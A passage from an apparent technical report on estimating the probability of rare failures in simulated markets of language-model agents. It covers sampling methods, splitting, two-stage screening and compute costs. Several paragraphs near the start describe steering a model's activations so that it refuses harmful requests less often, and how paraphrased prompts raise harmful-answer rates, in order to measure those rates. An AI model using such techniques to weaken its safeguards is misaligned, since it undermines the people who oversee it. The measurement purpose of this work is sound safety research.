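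Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model under test. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activations as it writes so that it refuses less often. They weight the resulting answers to recover the original model's probabilities. Across five small models and 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

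Testing a model with a single answer to each request can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

Harmless-looking changes in wording also had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after a paraphrase. A market tester who measured an agent's reaction to one wording of a supplier's complaint would know very little about its reaction to complaints in general.

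In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the distorted model to make the rare event more common, penalizing it at every token for moving away from the original model. The penalty grows when a few samples start to account for most of the total weight, a sign that the distorted model keeps producing the event in the same few ways.

In most of their 319 test events, a particular token appears in a short text that follows "Once upon a time". The token can appear at any position and after many different sequences of words, so one example is little help in estimating the total probability. These events are artificial, but the researchers could compute their probabilities independently, down to one in a billion. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100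 samples on GPT-2 Small to come within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even with training included, the method used about 950 times less compute.

The advantage disappears for more common events. For three words that had to appear in a given order, with a total probability of about 1 in 10,000, the trained model needed 256 samples and plain sampling needed 29,000. But with training included, the method took more than twice as much compute as plain sampling. A market that freezes once in 10,000 runs is about as rare, so a tester who only wants the right order of magnitude might do better to use plain sampling than to train distorted agents.

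Distorting what agents write is also much harder in a long run than in a short text. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every token, and the market produces about 400,000 tokens. If the logarithm of each ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of only 0.01, the logarithm of the whole weight would have a standard deviation of 6.3. Weights would then routinely differ by a factor of several hundred, and a few runs would dominate the estimate. Distorting only the 20 outage draws is safer. Angell and colleagues have worked out how to multiply the weights over several turns of a conversation, but they leave testing this to future work.

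Dorman and colleagues' program cuts a finished text at some point, has the original, undistorted model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result using a rule that favours unusual texts. Yang and colleagues tested this method on their own token events, with a larger computing budget than they gave their own method. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Because the method changes one text a little at a time, it has difficulty reaching failures that look nothing like the current text.

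### Estimates that are too low or too high

Parulekar and Liu show that the best method can depend on which mistake the tester most wants to avoid. They used Wu and Hilton's test, in which random inputs make a very small model choose a rare next token. The models had one to four layers, and the 256 tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input types.

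Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. A method by Wu and Hilton, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the activations, using the target token's lead over its strongest rival as the score. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

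When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting had the lowest error on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, the recombination method did best because its estimates were usually too high. One of the heavier penalties, a standard measure called the Itakura–Saito loss, is almost five times as large for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high.

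An operator deciding whether to open a market may prefer a method that tends to overestimate the risk of failure. An engineer comparing two versions of the market's rules needs a method with the same bias for both, because overestimating only one version's risk could reverse the comparison. In either case, the tester should choose the penalty before seeing the estimates.

Parulekar and Liu's method needs more computation than the recombination method. It also searches over internal activations instead of texts, so some of the states it counts may not correspond to any real input. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety guarantee.

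### What splitting would need in a market

López applied splitting to a simulated wireless network that has to recover from overload. Each run covers 60 seconds in steps of 50 milliseconds. A run fails if the delay for waiting data rises above a threshold (100 milliseconds in the standard setup) and stays there for five seconds. The program saves a checkpoint whenever a run first crosses a level, then copies the checkpoint and continues each copy with new random disturbances.

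The score has two parts:

$$g = \min\left(\frac{D}{\delta},\,1\right) + \frac{r}{H} ,$$

where $D$ is the current delay, $\delta$ the threshold, $r$ the number of steps in a row that the delay has been above it, and $H$ the number that counts as failure. The score first tracks how bad the delay is, and then how long it has lasted. López put the levels at 0.1, 1, 1.5 and 2. With a budget of five million steps, plain sampling could complete about 4,167 runs and could not measure a probability below about 1 in 4,000. Splitting produced estimates several orders of magnitude lower on the same budget, although plain sampling was too coarse to check them.

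This network is a single queue, and four numbers describe its whole state. In a market of 100 agents, each checkpoint would have to be a full snapshot, the kind that lets a tester avoid repeating model calls.

The score carries over more easily. Suppose the tester redefines a freeze as five consecutive rounds in which most orders go unfilled, so that a freeze in the middle of a run also counts. If $u$ is the share of orders unfilled in the latest round and $r$ the number of consecutive bad rounds so far, a similar score would be

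$$g = \min\left(\frac{u}{0.5},\,1\right) + \frac{r}{5} .$$

The checkpoint must then include $r$, because otherwise a restart would lose the record of how long the market had already been frozen. If a large seller's reserve can hide the damage, the score should also include the remaining stock.

The copies also need fresh randomness, because splitting restores a saved state and then needs different futures from it. Tree search over seeds, by contrast, requires the same inputs to lead back to the same state. Splitting can therefore use a hosted model whose replies vary, but a model that always gives the same reply can be a problem. If the agents always choose the most probable token and the server is batch-invariant, only the outages can differ between copies. With five rounds left, 90% of the copies would have no further outage and would play out identically. Stored replies cause the same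 problem if the program returns them to every copy. The tester would count the identical copies as many runs but learn no more from them than from one, so the estimate would look more precise than it is.

Splitting also saves less when a failure depends on a few sudden shocks. To estimate how often outages occur in both round 14 and round 15, the tester could save the market after the first outage and restart it 1,000 times. Each outage has a probability of 0.02, and there is no intermediate event at which to split further. Two levels of 1,000 runs would give an error of about 31%. Plain sampling would need around 25,500 runs to match that, so splitting reduces the number of runs by a factor of 13 instead of 70. Splitting works better for slow processes, such as falling stock or spreading distrust. The tester can handle the outages separately by making them more common and weighting the runs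 to compensate.

The saved checkpoints can also be used to test recovery. López restarted the network from the moment its delay became critical, under up to nine recovery settings, and ran 25 continuations of each to find the best balance between the cost of a faster recovery and the risk of the delay getting worse. A market tester could similarly restart nearly frozen markets with a rule that guarantees payment during outages and count how many recover.

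## The cost of searching a population and ways to reduce it

The aircraft search easily met condition 3, which calls for rollouts that take little compute. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations on each two-aircraft encounter, which required at most 100,000 simulator steps. In the invented market, 2,000 iterations take 40,000 rounds of 100 language-model calls each, or 4 million calls to search one starting scenario.

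### The bill for one search

Suppose an agent's prompt starts at 1,100 tokens of instructions and grows by 200 tokens a round as new messages, offers and results arrive. Over 20 rounds it averages 3,000 tokens. If each reply has 200 tokens, as before, one run reads 6 million tokens and writes 400,000. In general, a search costs

$$C = I N T\left[c_{\text{in}}\left(b + \frac{h(T-1)}{2}\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,w\right],$$

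where $I$ is the number of iterations, $N$ the number of agents and $T$ the number of rounds. The prompt starts at $b$ tokens and grows by $h$ a round, each reply has $w$ tokens, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token read and written.

The table's prices for strong models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price for Amazon's Ergo, a large open-weight model, comes from TMTPost's *亚马逊云科技发布开放权重模型Amazon Ergo，每百万输出token定价3美元* (2026). The price for Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, is the most common one among the hosts that the comparison site AI Stats listed in May 2026.

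| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One run | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $80 | $160,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $64 | $128,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $32 | $64,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | $1 / $3 | $7.20 | $14,400 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.14 / $0.40 | $1 | $2,000 |

The aircraft researchers searched 100 encounters. Searching 100 starting scenarios for the market would cost $6.4 million on Opus 5.5. A tester who cannot replay runs, and so averages ten runs per iteration, would pay $64 million.

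A run with more rounds has both more calls and longer prompts, so the total number of tokens grows faster than the number of rounds. Adding agents has the same effect if every agent reads all the others' messages.

| Change to the market | One run on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| None | $32 |
| Prompts twice as long | $56 |
| 40 rounds | $96 |
| 200 agents, each reading as much as before | $64 |
| 200 agents, reading in proportion to their number | $94 |
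| 1,000 agents, reading in proportion to their number | $1,688 |

Prices from real agent work suggest that these sums are on the low side. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 costs an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. A market agent on the same model costs $0.64 for an entire run. If each of the 100 agents did one such coding task per run, the search would cost $1.3 million. Answers in the driving-planner study cost less, at about 0.4 cents each, which is between the 1.6 cents for a market call on Opus 5.5 and the 0.05 cents for one on Gemma. Both comparisons involve single agents, so they check the price of a call or a task but not the number of calls a population needs.

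The price per token can also be a poor guide to total cost. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but at its highest effort setting it averaged $12.82 per FrontierCode task for nearly the same score. Fable's reasoning is always on, and 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, charged as output, would add $80 to a $64 run.

Time is less of an obstacle than money, provided the agents can answer in parallel. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) gives the model's speed as 98 tokens per second, so a round takes about two seconds and 2,000 runs take 23 hours. The same runs would take 95 days if the agents answered one at a time. Both estimates leave out the time the model spends reasoning and reading prompts. The stablecoin simulation took 45 to 90 seconds a step, and at that pace 2,000 market runs would take three to six weeks.

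### Reusing shared beginnings

A market with outages in rounds 14 and 15 is an ordinary market until round 14. A tester who has saved some ordinary markets can therefore branch from them at the start of round 14 and run only the last seven of the 20 rounds. This cuts the calls by 65% but the cost by only 54%, because the late rounds have the longest prompts. Across all possible pairs of outages, the earlier one comes in round 7 on average, so branching saves 30% of the calls and about 20% of the cost. As with splitting, runs that branch from the same saved market share the chance events of its early rounds, so the tester needs a few dozen saved markets.

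Prompt caching saves more. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins the same way. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes, $0.20 to read it from the cache, and $4 to read it without caching. In the market, an agent's prompt in one round can be the previous round's prompt with 200 tokens added. Over a run, the agents then store 490,000 tokens and read 5.5 million from the cache. This reduces the cost of input from $24 to $3.55 and the cost of the whole run from $32 to $11.55.

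Caching does not change what the agents read, so it does not make the test less realistic, but the tester has to put anything that changes at the end of the prompt. If an agent rewrites its memory at the top of its prompt, the tester pays the full price again for everything below. The calculation also assumes that the provider caches prompts this short. Caching saves proportionally less on small models. Doubleword, which hosts Gemma 4 26B, charges a quarter of the normal price for cached input, while Anthropic charges a twentieth on Opus 5.5.

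Anthropic also halves its prices for work submitted in batches to be done later, and the discount combines with caching. A tester with a fixed list of runs can use it by submitting the same round of every run together. The discount is of little use for tree search, since each iteration depends on the results of earlier ones.

### Replacing most of the agents

If ten agents stay on Opus 5.5 and 90 move to Gemma, a run costs $4.10 before caching. Scripted agents and aggregate models, such as a formula for how many buyers haggle after an outage, cost almost nothing. But replacing the 90 small models with a formula saves only another 90 cents a run. For this market the small models are worth the extra money, because a formula removes every failure that starts with a misread message or a rumour. The formula would also be based mostly on ordinary rounds, while the search is meant to find rounds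 in which ordinary behaviour breaks down.

Running some of the agents on a different model changes what is being tested. Agents in a deployed population that runs on one model share that model's weaknesses, and a market with 90 agents on another model may have different weaknesses.

### Searching fewer settings

Limiting the disturbances can also shrink the search. When the only disturbance is an outage, there are 211 ways to have at most two outages in 20 rounds: one with none, 20 with one and 190 with two. The tester can try all 211, which account for 99.3% of all runs.

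The tester can often rule out longer sequences without running them. A sequence's score, $p(x)\,f(x)$, cannot exceed its probability, which is about 1 in 176,000 for any particular three outages. Once the tester has found a pair of outages that freezes the market in more than one run in 49, no set of three can be the most likely failure.

This works for events that affect the whole market. It can't detect anything that begins with one agent's odd decision unless the tester adds such decisions to the list, and there are 4,000 of them.

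### Finding failures cheaply and carrying them over

Besides saving money on individual runs, a cheap, simple simulator can produce results that guide a later search in an accurate one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used this approach with two driving simulators in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, again with a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing.

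They transferred the failures from the simple simulator to the accurate one with the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen devised to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. Here the demonstration is a crash from the simple simulator. A neural network that chooses the disturbances starts training in the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of that crash, where it has few disturbances left to choose. Each time a batch of runs contains a crash, the starting point moves back four steps, until the network can cause a crash from the beginning. The network's choices are partly random, so it can depart from the demonstration where the two simulators differ.

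Some crashes occur only because the simple simulator is wrong. If a limited amount of training produces no crash, the algorithm moves the starting point back anyway, and it discards the demonstration after five such moves in a row. Rejecting these demonstrations takes little computation because most of the attempts start near the end and are short.

| What the simple simulator lacked | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, two stages | Simple steps |
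|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Precise positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| A filter for noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| A realistic laser sensor | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The two-stage search needed only 5% to 44% as many accurate steps as the direct search, and it found more probable crashes. In three of the four cases, though, it took more steps in total. With the missing filter, it is cheaper than the direct search only if a simple step costs less than about a quarter of an accurate one. A market run on Gemma costs a thirty-second of one on Opus 5.5, so this condition is easy to meet.

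Starting with the network already trained in the simple simulator further reduced the number of steps in the accurate one, in two cases to 6% of what the direct search needed. At other times this approach found no crash, and Koren and colleagues recommend falling back on an untrained network when that happens. They also connected the method to DriveSim, NVIDIA's industrial simulator, where it found a crash in 4,060 steps over ten hours. Each step took about nine seconds, which is close to the pace of a language-model market.

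The driving simulators differed in precision and sensors, but they contained the same car software. Two markets run by different models differ in the behaviour under test, and several steps of the method then stop working as designed:

- The algorithm restarts the accurate simulator at a known point along the demonstration. Koren and colleagues got these points by feeding the simple simulator's disturbances into the accurate one. The same outages produce a different market on each run, so there is no single "round 14" to return to. The tester could load the text of the cheap market into agents on the strong model, but those agents would then be working from notes they might never have written.
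- One crash is enough to move the starting point back, but a single freeze in a market may be luck.
- Five unsuccessful attempts discard the demonstration. If an outage freezes the market in 3% of runs, five attempts of ten runs each would still reject it 22% of the time.
- Each batch of training takes 5,000 steps. In the market that is 500,000 calls, or $8,000 on Opus 5.5 without caching. With 20 yes-or-no choices, a network is more machinery than the problem needs.

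Outages carry over easily because an outage in round 14 means the same thing in both markets. Starting tests late in the run, where they are short, also carries over. Disturbances made of text are harder to carry over, since wording that confuses one model may not confuse another.

Koren and colleagues concede that some failures in the accurate simulator may have no close counterpart in the simple one, and that biasing the search towards the simple simulator's failures could make these harder to find. They accept this risk because they want to find one likely and instructive failure. They warn that the same bias could badly distort an estimate of the total probability of failure.

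### Splitting the scene into pairs

Corso and colleagues reduced the computation needed to search their left-turn scene by splitting it into four smaller problems, each with the tested car and one of the four others. They gave each car 900 possible states, which combine its position, speed, lane and turn signal. Two cars have 810,000 combinations of states, few enough to work through, while five cars have about 6 × 10¹⁴.

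For each pair they calculated $v(s)$, the probability that a collision follows from state $s$, by starting at the collisions and working backwards. The search then picks disturbance $x$ with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that $x$ leads to. With exact values of $v$, every run ends in a collision, and each collision appears as often as it would among real ones. For the full scene, a neural network blends the four pair values with a fifth value that it learns from runs with all five cars. With these approximate values, 22% of runs ended in a collision, about 200 times the rate under plain sampling. In the published example, a car signals a turn but drives straight on, and the tested car pulls out in front of it.

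That failure needs only two cars. If a failure needs three, $v$ is zero for every pair, and the formula never picks a disturbance with $v = 0$. Only the fifth value could reveal such failures, but it is learned from runs that the pair values steer away from them. The three aircraft in the ACAS X experiments are a clear example of this problem, because each pair had reached a sensible agreement.

Testing agents in pairs misses many market failures. The seller in *BazaarBench* who promised one tablet to two buyers would pass a test with either buyer alone, and a freeze hardly makes sense with only two agents. Testing pairs also takes many calls. A market of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and running each once takes as many calls as 99 full markets. The method also needs states that a program can list, which rules out agents whose state is a page of text. Splitting into pairs is still useful for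 finding one-to-one failures, such as a buyer who can be persuaded to hand over its money, but not for finding freezes.

### Whether failures recur with another model

The two-stage approach is useful only if failures on Gemma help predict failures on Opus. The evidence that they do is mixed, and little of it concerns populations of agents.

Some failures transfer from one model to another. The amount of unsafe text that Hardy and colleagues' attackers elicited depended little on which model they attacked. Corso and colleagues cite work by Uesato and others, who used earlier versions of a learned agent to find failures in the final one. This suggests that an older or smaller model from the same family may be a better stand-in than an unrelated model at the same price.

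Other failures do not transfer between models. Zhang and Yang's second set of attacks drew far less information from a larger model, and in the repository study the share of harmful favours differed widely between models. Chen's resource games come closest to a direct test on groups, because all the agents in a game ran on one model and only the model changed between games. The safest rule for one model could be the most dangerous for another, so a tester who screened rules on a cheap model might send the wrong ones on to the next stage.

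Similar scores on one benchmark do not guarantee that two models will behave alike, either. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo and Opus 5.5 score 70.0 and 69.5 on a test of office automation, but 21.3 and 61.2 on a test of scientific work at the command line. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also lists a change of model among the things that can alter behaviour developers had already accepted.

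A low-compute market should be used only to decide where to look. Every candidate that fails there must fail again on the deployed model before it counts. This rules out false leads but misses failures that the low-compute market cannot produce, so part of the budget should go to running the deployed model on candidates that looked harmless in that market.

### The market search, rewritten

Suppose the deployed agents run on Opus 5.5, which the tester rents and cannot replay exactly. The tester could use caching, saved markets and a cheap first stage to search for the most likely pattern of outages as follows.

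1. Run the deployed market 50 times without outages and save its state at the start of every round.
2. Build the same market with all 100 agents on Gemma. Run each of the 211 patterns of at most two outages five times, and record the share of orders filled, the stock left and any other measure of how close the market came to freezing.
3. Pick the 20 patterns that look worst, weighing damage against probability, and add ten at random from the rest.
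4. Test these 30 on the deployed model. For each pattern, take ten of the saved markets, restart them at the first outage and count how many freeze.
5. If a pair of outages freezes the market every time, a single outage that does so in more than one run in 49 is the likelier failure. Take the three single outages that came closest and continue each 150 times, three times from every saved market. If one of them never freezes the market, the tester can be about 95% confident that its rate is below that threshold.
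6. Run the two leading patterns 20 times each from round 1, score them, and keep a recording of one freeze.

| Stage | Model | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary markets | Opus 5.5 | 100,000 | $580 |
| Screening 211 patterns | Gemma 4 31B | 2,110,000 | $1,060 |
| Testing 30 patterns | Opus 5.5 | 420,000 | $2,690 |
| Testing three single outages | Opus 5.5 | 315,000 | $2,590 |
| Confirmation | Opus 5.5 | 80,000 | $460 |
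| Total | | 3,025,000 | $7,380 |

The table is based on a first outage in round 7 on average for the 30 patterns, and around round 14 for the three single outages. The original search would have cost $64,000 with exact replay, or $640,000 with the ten runs per iteration that a hosted model needs. The tester knows all the runs within each stage in advance, so they can run in parallel, and the batch discount could cut the Opus cost by up to half if the cached text lasts from one round to the next.

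Much of the saving comes from having only one kind of disturbance. With five kinds of market-wide event, such as a bad price feed or a jump in demand, there are 5,051 patterns of at most two events, and screening them all would cost about $25,000 even on Gemma. Allowing three events raises the number to 166,751 and the cost to more than $800,000. At that point screening every pattern is no longer practical, and tree search becomes useful again in the second step, where 2,000 iterations in the cheap market cost $2,000. The later steps stay the same.
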